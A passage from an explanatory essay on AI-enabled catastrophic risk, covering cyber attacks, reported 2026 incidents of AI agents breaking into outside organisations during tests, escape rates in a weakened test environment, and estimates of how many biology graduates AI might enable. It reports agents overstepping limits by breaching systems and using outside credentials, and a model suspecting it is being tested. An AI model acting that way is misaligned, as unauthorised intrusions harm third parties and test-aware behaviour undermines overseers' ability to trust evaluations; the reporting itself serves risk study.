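AI could weaken this reassurance by letting one person attack many different systems at once, which used to require a large team. A cyber attack could also help someone steal what they need for a deadlier kind of attack. I think a cyber attack alone could plausibly kill hundreds or thousands of people. Millions of deaths are much less plausible, though nobody has measured the chance of either. So not everyone who can take over a company's network belongs in Sotos's count of capable actors.

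### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In 2026, some AI agents broke into outside systems without being told to. In July, OpenAI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. Threatening users with punishment can't deter harm that no user intended, but threats can still make developers more careful about how they train and contain their agents. Some newer models seem less likely to break out. In a deliberately weakened test environment where most tasks could be solved only by escaping, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. But Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often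 than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Measured and inferred increases

Researchers have found that AI has a large effect on biological knowledge and on work done at a computer, and they have measured how far agents get in simulated cyber attacks. In the only large laboratory trial, AI had a small and uncertain effect on novices, and the models tested are now more than a year old. Everything else is inferred, including how much 2026 models help in the lab, how much trained people gain, and how many of them could also get the materials and carry out an attack.

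The inferred part could be very large. Esvelt's estimate of 30,000 people able to assemble a known virus included only people with doctorates. Jia and colleagues cite 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022. At that rate, about 1.3 million would be awarded in a decade. If AI enabled all of these graduates to cause a catastrophe, the middle estimate based on airline pilots would imply an attempt about every 14 months.

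No study shows that AI has done this for biology graduates, and many of them would presumably still lack the materials or the patience. A trial could test part of the inference by giving biology graduates 2026 models and asking them to make something harmless with equipment and supplies they find themselves.
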